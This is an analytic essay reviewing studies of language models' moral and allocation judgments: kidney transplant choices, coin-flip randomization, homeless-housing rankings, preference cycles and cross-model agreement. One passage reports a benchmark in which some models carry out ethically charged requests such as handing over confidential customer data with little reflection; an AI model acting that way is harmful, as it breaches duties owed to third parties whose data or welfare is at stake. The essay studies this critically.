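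Adding up the points gives Rosa the kidney, because her two advantages together outweigh Karl's youth. A rule that compares age first gives it to Karl, regardless of their other traits. The points reproduce the whole human order, and the age-first rule reproduces DeepSeek's. The two orders agree on 27 of the 28 pairs and differ only on Rosa and Karl. Pairs that differ in a single trait can't separate the rules, since both always favor the younger, lighter-drinking or healthier patient. Models can therefore agree with people on each trait and still disagree about which patient should get the kidney.

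Dickerson and colleagues compare the models' behavior to a strict priority, under which no amount of one value makes up for another. Their design can't establish that the models follow such a rule, because adding up points would also produce DeepSeek's order if youth were worth 6 points instead of 4. The ages are also 40 years apart, so a model might put age first here and still choose a healthy 35-year-old over a sick 30-year-old. In the first set of cases, DeepSeek-R1 chose the 32-year-old parent over the 18-year-old in 35 percent of its replies, so age does not always decide even that model's choice.

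The match between people and the two Gemini models is also fragile. Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the healthy young heavy drinker above the healthy old light drinker by a win rate of 61 to 58 percent, but at temperature 0 the order was reversed (59 to 60). The rankings changed more when the researchers asked each question in a new conversation, so that the models couldn't see their earlier answers. GPT-4o and Claude, which had put drinking first, now put age first. When choosing between a young heavy drinker and an old light drinker of the same health, Llama and Gemini 1.5 Pro picked whichever patient came first in the prompt. For these four models, any ranking of age against drinking therefore applies only to one way of asking the questions.

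A ranking of traits also doesn't show which principle a model is applying. A model may choose a 30-year-old over a 70-year-old for efficiency, because the younger patient will gain more years of life, or because the older patient has already had a long life. It may rank a drinker lower on the grounds that drinkers deserve less or that the new kidney will fail sooner.

Kyle Boerstler and colleagues designed the third set of cases so that some have an obvious answer and others divide people. In the obvious cases, more than 90 percent of people typically gave the same answer, and the models gave it too. In several of the divisive ones, most models went against the human majority. They gave more weight to the years of life a patient would gain and the hours the patient could work afterwards, while people gave more weight to obesity and time on the waiting list. The weight on years and working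 hours suggests a concern for efficiency. But the models also refused to overlook serious crimes for the sake of a patient's children, which looks more like a judgment about what the patient deserves.

### The coin nobody flips

Dickerson and colleagues repeated the 14 pairs with a third option, "Flip a coin", so that respondents could avoid choosing a patient. People used it fairly evenly across the cases. Models rarely used it, and even Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that chose it most often, did so much less than people.

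Someone may flip a coin because they can't decide, or because they have decided that both patients should have an equal chance. The researchers tried to tell these reasons apart by replacing the coin flip option with statements such as "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information". The models rarely chose any of these statements.

Further training made some models more willing to use the coin. Dickerson and colleagues took 30 decisions from each of 132 people, 3,960 in total, and used them to train four openly available models. They used a cheap method that adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged. They then tested the models on ten further decisions by each person. The table shows the percentage of decisions predicted correctly:

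| Model | Two options, before | Two options, after | With a coin, before | With a coin, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.3 | 69.3 | 40.9 | 57.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9 | 73.6 | 45.9 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 58.0 | 76.7 | 45.2 | 65.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.1 | 72.1 | 41.4 | 56.4 |
| Simple decision tree | – | 77.6 | – | 64.4 |

Before training, the models did little better than chance at choosing between two patients. After training, the best of them did about as well as a decision tree, a much simpler program that sorts cases by a few yes-or-no questions about the patients. The models had therefore learned the general pattern of the answers.

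The models were better at learning how often to flip a coin than at learning which cases to flip it in. More than 60 percent of their coin flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they did not flip in more than three quarters of the cases where the person had. Some of these errors were unavoidable because people disagree with one another.

### Responsible, but not less deserving

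In another kidney experiment, models usually chose a random draw. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, adapted cases that Lok Chan and colleagues had given to people. In each case, Patient B smokes, drinks heavily, abuses drugs or eats badly, which may have damaged their kidneys. Patient A has none of these habits but is otherwise identical. The researchers tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without written reasoning before the answer, for a total of 19 configurations.

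In the first version, a doctor has already given the kidney to Patient A because of B's behavior. Respondents then rate from 1 (definitely no) to 5 (definitely yes) whether B is responsible for the behavior, the organ failure and not being selected.

| Is Patient B responsible for … | People | Models with reasoning | Models without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| the behavior? | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.45 |
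| the organ failure? | 3.94 | 3.91 | 3.66 |
| not being selected? | 3.56 | 3.55 | 3.23 |

The models that reasoned first gave nearly the same average answers as people. When B had given up the habit after the diagnosis, people and models rated B's responsibility for the behavior about the same, but they lowered B's responsibility for not being selected, by 0.79 points among people and 0.89 among models.

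In the second version, respondents give the kidney to A or B, or leave the decision to chance. B has stopped the behavior, and a doctor expects B to recover as well and live as long as A. Of the human respondents, 67.6 percent chose A and 3.2 percent chose B, which leaves about 29 percent for a random decision. The models chose a random decision in 82.6 percent of their answers. Models with reasoning chose A 9.4 percent of the time, compared with 24.7 percent for those without.

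Both patients need the kidney equally and would benefit equally, so need, efficiency and maximin favor neither. Only desert favors A, so the case tests desert separately from the other three principles. Most people used desert to break the tie, but most models did not.

Hosseini and colleagues also varied whether the patients had known about the health risk. Ratings here run from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). People's average ratings hardly depended on whether the patients had known, but the models' did.

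| Statement | People, average | Models, patient knew the risk | Models, patient couldn't easily have known |
|---|---|---|---|
| B was responsible for the behavior | 5.95 | 6.38 | 3.87 |
| B was responsible for the kidney failure | 5.17 | 5.07 | 2.08 |
| It is B's own fault that B got no kidney | 4.84 | 3.82 | 1.45 |
| Deciding on the basis of the behavior would be unfair | 3.90 | 5.30 | 6.21 |

When the patient knew the risk, models agreed with people about responsibility for the illness but disagreed about fault for the denial of care. In the models' judgments, responsibility for the illness did not carry over to the denial of care. When the patient couldn't easily have known the risk, the models didn't hold the patient very responsible even for the behavior. They were about as lenient when a person or an AI agent had wrongly told the patient that the behavior was safe.

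"Gap" is a slightly misleading name for this, because someone can consistently believe that a smoker is responsible for his illness and that hospitals should treat smokers like everyone else. The close agreement about "not being selected" in the first version is also weaker than it looks, since B's behavior was the reason for the doctor's choice in that story, and a respondent can say so without approving. People's average unfairness rating of 3.90 is almost exactly neutral, although two thirds of them gave the kidney to A.

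Hosseini and colleagues examined 450 written explanations from five configurations to find out why models randomize. In 279 cases, the model had rated B highly responsible but still decided randomly. In 97 percent of those, it acknowledged B's responsibility and then gave a reason such as equal treatment. The researchers classified the explanations mainly by keywords, and two configurations supplied explanations written for the reader instead of their internal reasoning, so the results are better evidence of how models justify randomizing than of what causes it.

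The size of the effect depends on the procedure and the model. The models answered many similar cases in one conversation. When the researchers instead asked each question separately, random decisions fell from 83 to 64 percent. Llama 4 Scout almost always chose A and never randomized.

### Why models randomize in one study and not the other

The wording of the option to avoid picking a patient doesn't explain the difference between the two kidney studies. Hosseini and colleagues relabelled this option for five models, which chose it 79 percent of the time as "decide randomly", 74 percent as "flip a coin" and 59 percent as "decline to choose". Some of the models' reluctance to pick a patient therefore remains even when the option no longer gives patients equal chances.

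Their explanation is that Dickerson and colleagues' patients differed in ways that people commonly consider relevant, such as age, while their own patients differed only in blameworthy behavior. This doesn't account for the three of the 14 pairs that differed only in drinking. The doctor's statement that both patients have the same prospects may be a better explanation, because without it a model can treat drinking as a sign that the transplant will do less good.

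Two further results fit this explanation. When Dickerson and colleagues asked their questions in separate conversations, Gemini 1.5 Pro always flipped the coin in two of the three drinking-only pairs, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 always did so in one. Drinking alone seems to have had little influence on these models' choices. Hosseini and colleagues also tested a case about hip surgery, in which smoking raises the risk of infection. Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning always randomized in the kidney and lung cancer cases about smoking, but it chose the non-smoker in 85 percent of the hip cases. But most other models changed little, and the average difference between the three kinds of treatment could be due to chance.

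The two studies also have only one model in common, Llama 3.3 70B, and newer models may be more likely to randomize. Researchers could settle the question by giving current models the three drinking-only pairs with and without the doctor's statement.

### Ranking households for housing

People decide who gets scarce housing every day, so researchers can compare models with official practice as well as survey answers. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) used records from homeless services in St. Louis. It began with ten pairs of households that 458 online participants had judged in a study by Amanda Kube and colleagues. In each pair, one household gets long-term transitional housing with a caseworker, and the other gets a place in an emergency shelter.

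When participants saw estimates of each household's risk of becoming homeless again within two years, some favored the household at higher risk and others the one at lower risk. Pokharel and colleagues call the first approach vulnerability-oriented and the second outcome-oriented. They asked eight models about each pair of households ten times. When the models saw only the risk estimates, GPT-3.5 was consistently vulnerability-oriented and the other seven were consistently outcome-oriented. When the models saw only facts such as income, disability and number of children, they usually repeated their answer for a given pair but switched approach from one pair to the next, as people had done.

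The researchers conclude that models resemble lay people. The resemblance is fairly loose, since it is only that both choose consistently only when they have risk estimates. Unlike the models, about a third of people became more outcome-oriented when they had to predict the risks before choosing.

The "outcome-oriented" choice can also be inefficient. Suppose transitional housing would lower one family's risk from high to medium, while another family's risk is low with or without it. The outcome-oriented choice is the second family, although housing the first would be more efficient because only that family's risk would fall.

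In the second experiment, Pokharel and colleagues had models compare real households by their answers to an official questionnaire. The records were confidential, so the researchers used two small models that they could run on their own computers, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B. Comparing every pair would have taken too long, so they sampled about 40 percent at random. They calculated a ranking with a method related to Bradley–Terry, in which an imaginary walker keeps moving from a household to one that beat it. The households where the walker spends the most time rank highest. Like any single ranking, this one would hide cycles.

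They ran the whole procedure twice per model and compared the results with the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire score that over a thousand North American communities have used to measure vulnerability. The table shows Spearman correlations, with one figure per run in the columns for the VI-SPDAT:

| Group | Households | Llama, between runs | Llama with VI-SPDAT | DeepSeek, between runs | DeepSeek with VI-SPDAT |
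|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 325 | 0.25 | −0.18, −0.19 | 0.48 | 0.12, 0.07 |
| Families | 698 | 0.13 | −0.07, −0.20 | 0.28 | 0.22, 0.17 |
| Young people | 561 | 0.20 | −0.15, −0.16 | 0.03 | 0.06, 0.04 |

A family near the top of the list in one run could easily be near the bottom in the next. Correlations with St. Louis's other official score, which measures medical frailty, were also close to zero (−0.03 to 0.16).

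Random variation can't fully explain why the models' rankings disagree with the VI-SPDAT. As a rough rule, a ranking's correlation with an outside score can't exceed the square root of the correlation between two runs of that ranking. For Llama and single adults, that limit is about 0.5, yet the correlations with the VI-SPDAT are negative. The prompt may be partly responsible. The official policy is to house the most vulnerable first, but Pokharel and colleagues only asked the models which household to "prioritize for transitional housing" and treated the chosen household as the one the model ranked as more vulnerable. A model that favors households with good prospects would tend to put the most vulnerable last, producing negative correlations like Llama's. To find out whether models can follow the official policy, the researchers would need to state it in the prompt.

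Finally, they checked which rankings predicted who actually received intensive housing help. The measure is the chance that a randomly chosen recipient ranks above a randomly chosen non-recipient, so 0.5 means that a ranking is useless:

| Group | VI-SPDAT | Frailty score | Llama, two runs | DeepSeek, two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.62, 0.62 | 0.52, 0.51 |
| Families | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.52, 0.54 | 0.51, 0.54 |
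| Young people | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.51, 0.53 | 0.54, 0.51 |

The official scores have a clear advantage only for single adults, and even there Llama did slightly better than the frailty score. For families and young people, nothing predicted the decisions well. The decisions depend heavily on which homes are free when a household applies, and none of the rankings includes that information.

The first experiment used mostly large models and short tables of facts, while the second used small models and questionnaires with 35 to 54 questions. Any of these differences could have produced the contrast in results, so the two experiments do not show that models judge like lay people and unlike officials.

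### Lay people or official rules?

The right baseline depends on what the model is used for. If a city wants help applying a policy it has already adopted, the baseline should be that policy. Applicants are entitled to equal treatment under the same rules, and agreement with online participants doesn't excuse a departure from them. The official score is still an imperfect standard. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that critics have accused the VI-SPDAT of bias against some groups and of oversimplifying people's needs.

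Past decisions are a poor training target because a model that learned to copy them would also copy the effects of the housing shortage. They may still contain useful knowledge. In earlier research, Pokharel, Sanmay Das and Patrick Fowler found that caseworkers sometimes gave intensive help to less vulnerable households that benefited more from it. If a city wants to learn from those choices, it should change its policy openly instead of letting a model imitate the exceptions.

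Lay opinion matters more when the question is what the policy should be, such as whether smokers should wait longer for a kidney. But a policy that most respondents favor may still be unfair to the minority or to the patients. The people surveyed about kidneys also came mainly from Western countries, and other societies may think differently about blame.

### When people disagree and change their minds

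Dickerson and colleagues argue that a model should reproduce the distribution of human answers instead of always giving the majority's answer. This would be useful for predicting a survey, but it is a strange way to choose patients. Suppose 60 percent of people would give the kidney to Rosa and 40 percent to Karl. A model that always chooses Rosa matches the answers of 60 percent of people. A model that chooses her 60 percent of the time matches a randomly chosen person's answer only 52 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Its choice is also a lottery with unequal odds, which perhaps none of the respondents wanted. The researchers also suggest showing the user several defensible answers and how common each one is, which makes more sense.

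A 60–40 split can also come from two camps with firm views or from respondents who are all unsure and lean slightly towards Rosa. One survey can't distinguish these cases, but asking the same people again can. People with firm views will repeat their answers, whereas if every respondent independently chooses Rosa with a probability of 60 percent each time, about 48 percent will change theirs, although the overall split will stay about the same.

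Many people in the same study seem to follow their own rules. For each of 132 people, Dickerson and colleagues trained a small neural network on 20 of the person's answers and used it to predict the other 20. The predictions were right 82 percent of the time on average. Eight language models given the same 20 answers in the prompt were poor at inferring an individual's views, with only 51 to 64 percent of their predictions correct.

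People's answers are less consistent over longer periods. Boerstler and colleagues questioned their respondents in several sessions to test whether moral preferences last, and Hosseini and colleagues cite several studies of kidney choices that found substantial instability in individual answers. Some of those changes may come from carelessness and others from thinking the case over. This matters for training because a model should ignore careless answers but give more weight to considered ones. To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask people why they changed their minds and whether they still stand by the new answer after seeing the old one.

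## Whether a model has one ranking, and whether models share it

Researchers can test a model's consistency more strictly than a person's. A person asked the same question twice may remember the first answer or may have thought about the question since. A model asked each question in a new conversation has no memory of the others, so any change in its answer comes from either chance or something in the prompt.

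*Do large language models rank moral values?* also rules out chance, by reading the probabilities of the replies "1" and "2" directly from the model instead of counting sampled answers. The paper covers Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, all with reasoning switched off because the probabilities could not be extracted once a model had reasoned. Claude is missing because Anthropic doesn't provide these probabilities.

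Each prompt described two wrongs, in a sentence each, and asked which was morally worse. Every wrong violated one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority or sanctity. Only fairness, which here means avoiding favoritism and discrimination, has much to do with distribution. The seven principles make 21 pairs. The researchers assembled six blocks of pairs, from the most severe wrongs to the mildest, and presented each block in both orders, which gave 12 sets of answers per model and 60 in all. They then checked whether rankings could account for each set:

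| Test | What the 21 probabilities must fit | Sets that passed |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking, loosely followed | In every pair, the higher-ranked wrong wins at least 50% of the time | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking, firmly followed | In every pair, it wins at least 90% of the time | 8 of 60 |
| Mixture of rankings | The model draws one of several rankings for each answer, with fixed probabilities | 13 of 60 |

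Sixty percent is a poor result for a decision-maker but far above chance, since deciding every pair by coin flip would leave only about one set in 400 free of cycles. GPT-5.2 did best, and ten of its 12 sets fit a single ranking loosely and six fit one firmly. Nine of DeepSeek's sets fit a single ranking loosely, but none fit one firmly.

The poor fit of mixtures counts against Chawla and colleagues' proposal that a model draws one of several orderings before each answer, since any such mixture would pass this test. But the test does not allow for small deviations. If a model always picks A over B and B over C, a mixture requires it to pick A over C every time, so a model that did so 99 percent of the time would fail.

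### Reversing the two options

Each model had six blocks, for a total of 30. When the researchers swapped the two options in each pair, the ranking (or the cycles that prevented one) changed in 26 blocks. Of the four that stayed the same, three were GPT-5.2's and one was DeepSeek's. In one of Grok's blocks, physical care fell from first place to sixth, and the preference reversed in 18 of the 21 pairs.

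The figure of 26 understates the models' stability, because a swap of two neighbors counts as much as Grok's near-complete reversal. If each pair independently had a 9 percent chance of changing direction, about 26 of 30 blocks would contain at least one change.

A more serious worry is that some of the consistent rankings may come from position alone. Lists of pairs often follow a fixed order, so an option such as physical care always appears first in its pairs. A model that always answered "1" would then produce a perfectly consistent ranking, and the exact opposite ranking when the order was reversed. It would pass all three tests without comparing the options. Physical care never ranked last in the original order but ranked last in four of the rankings from the reversed order, which fits an influence of position. A consistent ranking from a single presentation order is therefore weak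 evidence that a model weighs the options.

### Cycles and unstable lists are different problems

A city that ranks 300 households can't inspect the win rate of every pair, so it needs a summary figure. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, compared two candidates. One is the coefficient of consistency, which Kendall and Smith introduced to measure a judge's reliability:

ζ = 1 − T / T_max

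Here T is the number of circular triads and T_max is the maximum possible number, which is n(n² − 1)/24 when the number of options n is odd. In every triad without a cycle, exactly one option beats the other two, so counting the pairs of options that each option beats, and adding up these counts, gives the number of triads without a cycle. Subtracting this from the total number of triads gives T.

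Suppose seven households have 6, 5, 3, 3, 3, 1 and 0 wins. The first household beats both others in 15 triads, the second in 10, and the three households with 3 wins in 3 each, for a total of 34. Seven households make 35 triads, so one is circular, and it consists of the three households with 3 wins. There can be at most 14 circular triads, so ζ is 1 − 1/14, or 0.93.

The other figure is Kendall's tau between two complete runs, which measures how stable the final list is. In theory, a program can do well on one figure and poorly on the other. If it drew a new random order for each run and answered every question according to that order, it would have no cycles, but its list would change between runs. Another program could always output the same alphabetical list even though its pairwise answers contained many cycles.

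In practice, too, the model with the fewest cycles may not have the most stable lists. Pokharel and colleagues had versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek rank three groups of people experiencing homelessness, as well as patients in emergency departments. Llama always had the fewest cycles, but Qwen had the most stable lists.

In simulated data from a Bradley–Terry model, longer lists of candidates improved ζ and the stability of the lists together, but in the real data ζ soon leveled off while stability kept improving. Unlike ζ, stability also depends on how many comparisons go into the list. Some of the disagreement between runs in the earlier St. Louis rankings may therefore have come from comparing only about 40 percent of the pairs.

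Neither figure measures whether a ranking is good. A model that always put disabled applicants last would get a perfect score on both, and Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can't detect a consistent bias. Cycles do show that part of a ranking is arbitrary. In the example, the model's own answers give the three middle households equal claims, so their places on the list depend on how the ranking method breaks the cycle.

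### When an improvement makes an option lose

Ajayi and colleagues tested consistency without having to decide how unrelated goals compare. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. Suppose a model prefers a clinic that handles only emergencies to a new school, but prefers the school to a clinic that also offers checkups. If it also prefers the clinic with checkups to the emergency-only clinic, its three preferences form a cycle.

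The researchers took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, making seven-step ladders. Human reviewers and GPT-5.5 checked the ladders, and 100 remained. Each step was then compared with the same 30 outside statements. For each statement, the seven win rates form a curve, which counts as coherent if it never falls as the steps go from worst to best.

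When models compared two steps of a ladder directly, they preferred the worse one only 2.7 percent of the time on average. But 40.5 percent of the curves fell at some point. The table shows six of the 16 configurations, and its last column gives the share of curves with a statistically reliable trend across the steps.

| Model | Better step chosen directly | Curves that never fall | Curves with a reliable trend |
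|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (reasoning) | 98.2% | 80.1% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini (reasoning) | 99.2% | 74.3% | 70.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.9% | 60.0% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.4 (reasoning) | 99.4% | 58.6% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (no reasoning) | 99.0% | 41.3% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 nano (no reasoning) | 95.8% | 25.3% | 86.1% |
| Average of all configurations | 97.3% | 59.5% | 77.2% |

A curve fails if it dips even once. Each curve has six steps up, so an 8 percent chance of a dip at each step would make about 40 percent of curves fail. Apart from the dips, most curves closely followed a steady trend, so the models did respond to the improvements.

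A bigger flaw in the coherence score is that it counts a flat curve as coherent. A model that chooses the school over all seven versions of the clinic never shows a fall, but it also shows no sensitivity to how good the clinic is. Claude's average win rates hardly rose across the steps, and it had the smallest share of curves with a reliable trend. Some of its lead may therefore come from refusing to trade certain outcomes at all, which could be a coherent position but is different from weighing them.

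Ajayi and colleagues dispute Mazeika and colleagues' claim that larger models have more coherent preferences. In the GPT-5.4 family, the middle-sized model scored highest on coherence, both with and without reasoning. Reasoning before the answer raised the scores of all three sizes by 17 to 33 percentage points. It changed other models' scores less. Claude gained 4 points and Nemotron 3 Super gained 2, while GLM-4.5 lost 9. So reasoning often helps but doesn't guarantee coherence. The unstable rankings of moral principles all came from models without reasoning, so they may overstate the problem for models that reason.

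### Which changes are reasonable?

A model can also give different answers because the question has changed in some relevant way. *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) uses a case about library funding that shows how hard this can be to judge. A manager with limited money must either expand the busy branches or spread the money across small ones so that everyone has equal access.

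The researchers put this case to GPT-OSS 20B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B in nine versions, three stressing duties, three stressing consequences and three stressing the manager's character. They translated the replies into logical formulas and looked for contradictions between replies to versions of the same kind. By their count, one of the 27 pairs was contradictory.

That pair came from Llama. In one prompt, rural branches would benefit far more from the money than city residents would gain in convenience, and Llama endorsed funding the small branches. In the other, an even division would overwhelm the busy branches and reduce total library use, and Llama replied that favoring the busy branches could be justifiable. The facts differ, so anyone who wants the largest total benefit should reach different verdicts. The replies also contradict each other only because the translation into a formula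 made funding the small branches an obligation, when Llama had called it "morally justifiable" and correct.

Llama defended the first prompt's conclusion by appealing to equality and social justice, although the prompt had argued from total benefit. In the versions about duty, the models tended to favor fairness in their verdicts, but in their reasoning they often recommended a balance, giving every branch a sustainable minimum and sending the surplus where it would be used most efficiently.

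Suppose the library has $1 million for one busy branch and four small ones. Equal shares would give each branch $200,000. A second plan would give each branch a minimum of $100,000 and the remaining $500,000 to the busy branch, for a total of $600,000 there. This plan resembles the rule that most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's student groups chose, which was to seek a high average while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. If a model's verdict favors equality but its reasoning supports the second plan, a researcher who records only the verdict will count the reply as support for equality, while a manager who follows the reasoning will give the busy branch three times as much as it would get under equal shares.

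The contradiction rate of up to 78 percent that Nokhiz and colleagues emphasize comes from a different case, about lying to a dying mother with dementia, where they counted conflicts in seven of nine pairs. In the example they print, the two replies mainly describe the decision in different terms, and neither contains a firm verdict that the other contradicts.

A practical test is whether someone could sensibly give the change as a reason for a different ranking. For example, "the busy branches would collapse" is a reason to change the budget, but "you listed the small branches first" is not. The rankings of moral principles varied between the severe and mild blocks, which may be fine by this test because the wrongs were different. They also varied with the order of the options, which fails the test.

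Changes of position are harder to interpret when they follow an argument. *Do language models have consistent moral views*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports an informal test of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. Llama fully reversed its position on one dilemma after an argument based on dignity. Another model tended to reverse its position after the stronger, more structured arguments, as a reasonable person might. But the post acknowledges that a model that changes its answer may only be reacting to confident language, and that one that keeps its answer may only have had less training to be agreeable. Testing the models with a bad argument in equally confident language would help to distinguish these explanations.

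Irrelevant changes affect people's moral judgments too. *Do large language models rank moral values?* cites research in which these judgments shifted with the order of the scenarios and the wording of the question, and leaves open whether the effects are larger in models. Earlier research found that people's moral judgments were transitive under suitable statistical models. However, researchers have to estimate a person's probabilities from repeated answers, so they allow for sampling error, whereas the language models' probabilities had to fit exactly.

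Even if order affected people and models equally, it could do more damage in a model. Caseworkers who read files in different orders will err in different directions, but if every office uses the same model with the same form, the errors all favor whoever the form lists first. Asking the model in both orders takes little extra work, and an office could send cases with conflicting answers to a person.

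### From questions to games

A model's ranking may stay the same when a question is reworded but still change in another kind of task. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave models 15 established tests of preferences, such as dividing money, and three games in which players' interests conflict. In a public goods game, for example, everyone gains if all contribute to a common pot, but each player gains more by keeping their money. The researchers used both the tests and the games to estimate how much weight a model gave to its own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment.

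The weights from the tests did not consistently predict how the models played the games. Estimates from one game did help predict choices in the others, so their choices were not random.

A model might give different weight to equality when it has to act on it. But the best move in a game depends on what the other players will do, so a model might also give equality the same weight and keep its money because it predicts that the others will keep theirs. Abels and colleagues try to allow for this by estimating how far ahead a model plans and how reliably it picks the best move. They also assigned the models 24 personas, so their results concern instructed priorities more than default ones. Still, a questionnaire about equality is uncertain evidence of how an agent would share a common fund with other agents.

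### How far models agree

Seror compared models' moral preferences in October 2024. Seven of the 39 models passed the consistency test, including at least one from every provider in the study. One was Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, so passing does not seem to require great ability.

Seror first estimated each model's ideal answer to the five moral questions, on a scale from 0 to 5. For the seven models that passed, the estimates lay between 2.2 and 3.06, close to the neutral midpoint of 2.5. These similar estimates may not show agreement between the models, because the lists of options were roughly balanced around the midpoint, so random choices would also have averaged near it.

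A second method avoids these estimates. Seror pooled about 20 randomly drawn choices from each of the seven models, then sorted the models into groups so that a single set of preferences could roughly explain each group's combined choices. Over 500 repetitions, GPT-4 and Llama 3.2 1B fell into the same group 24 percent of the time, the lowest figure for any pair. The highest was 48 percent, for Gemini 1.5 Flash, Qwen 1.5 110B and Mixtral 8x22B, and the average was 30 percent.

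Seror takes this as evidence of a shared core with meaningful variation. The variation is clear, since even the most similar models landed in different groups more than half the time. The shared core is less certain, because models that answered at random would also land in the same group sometimes. Until we know how often that would happen, an average of 30 percent is little evidence of a shared core.

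All these models are now at least two years old. The newer ones in *Do large language models rank moral values?* look far more alike, at least on average. The researchers averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets and derived one ranking from the result:

| Model | Average ranking, worst violation first | Sets with a firm ranking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Physical care, sanctity, liberty, fairness, emotional care, authority, loyalty | 6 of 12 |
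| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Physical care, sanctity, liberty, fairness, emotional care, authority, loyalty | 0 of 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Physical care, liberty, sanctity, fairness, emotional care, authority, loyalty | 0 of 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Physical care, liberty, sanctity, fairness, authority, emotional care, loyalty | 1 of 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | No single ranking, because of cycles | 1 of 12 |

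Four of the models rank the same item first and the same item last. Their full rankings are also similar, with a lowest Kendall's tau of 0.81 between any two. The models differ in how firmly they follow a ranking. GPT-5.2 and Gemini have identical rankings, but GPT-5.2 followed a ranking firmly in half of its sets and Gemini never did, so GPT-5.2 would probably be more predictable if a user asked which of two closely ranked violations was worse.

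In other studies too, models agree in one of these ways but not another. All eleven models in the rare-disease study put justice first, but its win rate varied between them. Agreement on the top item may be enough for a hospital that wants to know what comes first. A city that has money for its first three priorities needs agreement further down the list, and one that divides a budget needs to know how strongly the models favor each priority.

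The average rankings also reflect the models' actual answers less closely than they appear to. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from individual sets. The researchers call this an artifact of averaging. That is a little harsh, because averaging over both orders of the options is a sensible way to cancel a preference for the first one, and a single swap is enough to make two seven-item rankings differ. But the average also combines wrongs of very different severity, and a user who asks about one case gets the model's answer to that case, which may differ from the average ranking.

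The agreement at the top and bottom may have arisen because the models ranked the wrongs by severity, whatever principle each one violated. People had rated the violations of physical care as more severe than those of loyalty in every block. The same explanation could apply to most people in an earlier study, who also put physical care first and loyalty last.

The paper presents its averages as consistent with earlier findings that models prioritize care and fairness. The averages match those findings only for physical care, since fairness came fourth of seven in all four rankings and emotional care came fifth or sixth.

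### Duty, outcomes and obedience

Models seem to differ more when deciding whether to carry out a request. Benedict Brady's Philosophy Bench (2026), as reported in The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals*, gives models 100 everyday dilemmas in which a duty conflicts with a good outcome. In one, a doctor wants to bypass the protocol to enroll a minor in a cancer study. Recent Claude models favored duty most strongly, while Grok 4.2 leaned furthest towards outcomes. Claude Opus 4.7 carried out only 24 percent of the requests that would have violated a duty.

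The benchmark does not test distribution, and neither a sense of duty nor a concern for outcomes settles how much each person should get.

It may not fully separate duty from outcomes either. In another case, a sales executive demands confidential customer data before a deadline. A model might hand over the data to get the best outcome, or simply because it does what users ask. The Decoder describes Grok as carrying out ethically charged requests with little moral reflection, which sounds more like obedience than concern for consequences. Opus 4.7, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which come from three of the four companies whose models were tested, graded the replies by majority vote.

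System prompts, the standing instructions from whoever deploys a model, could change the results. Gemini 3.1 Pro shifted most when its system prompt told it to favor duty or outcomes. Two models that agree without such instructions may therefore disagree once two companies deploy them with different ones.

### Why models might agree

Some agreement between models comes from the questions rather than from the models' training. Any two sensible judges will agree that a severe wrong is worse than a mild one. The questions may also partly explain the high correlation between Claude's and DeepSeek's budgets, because some items need more money than others in any budget. Researchers have to exclude such agreement before they look for a cause in the models.

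The most common explanation for the remaining similarity between models is overlapping training text. Developers train their models on large collections of writing that probably overlap, and Seror suggests that the models' shared core reflects the dominant cultural and institutional views in that writing. Seror's study did not test this, because it used the models as released, without changing their training.

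The ladders of Ajayi and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. Without reasoning, only 38 percent of curves about personal freedom and 40 percent of those about religion never fell, compared with 68 percent for life and species. The researchers argue that people write contradictory things about freedom and religion, and that the models reproduce the contradictions. This is plausible, but the same pattern could appear if models put the survival of a species ahead of nearly everything at every step, because a flat curve never falls. A direct test would train otherwise identical models on different collections of text.

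DeepSeek comes closest to a natural experiment on the effect of national origin, because its training text is mostly Chinese and English. Its average ranking of moral principles matches GPT-5.2's except that two adjacent principles are swapped. This is some evidence against a large effect of national origin, but the two models were probably trained on much of the same English text, and the questions were in English.

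Post-training could also make models more alike if companies reward similar answers. Dickerson and colleagues showed that training on human kidney decisions can change how a model chooses between people, but this doesn't establish that post-training explains why commercial models agree. *MoReBench* (Chiu 2026) found that models favor certain moral frameworks, especially Bentham's utilitarianism and Kant's duty-based ethics, and suggests that this might be a side effect of common training methods. Those two frameworks often support opposite choices, so models could favor both without sharing a ranking.

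The best evidence would come from comparing models before and after post-training. Ajayi and colleagues include one such pair, the base and finished versions of GLM-4.5. The share of curves that never fell was 10.1 percent for the base model and 79.5 percent for the finished model without reasoning. Much of this gap is probably due to scoring, because they scored the base model by its probabilities and the finished model by its answers at temperature zero.

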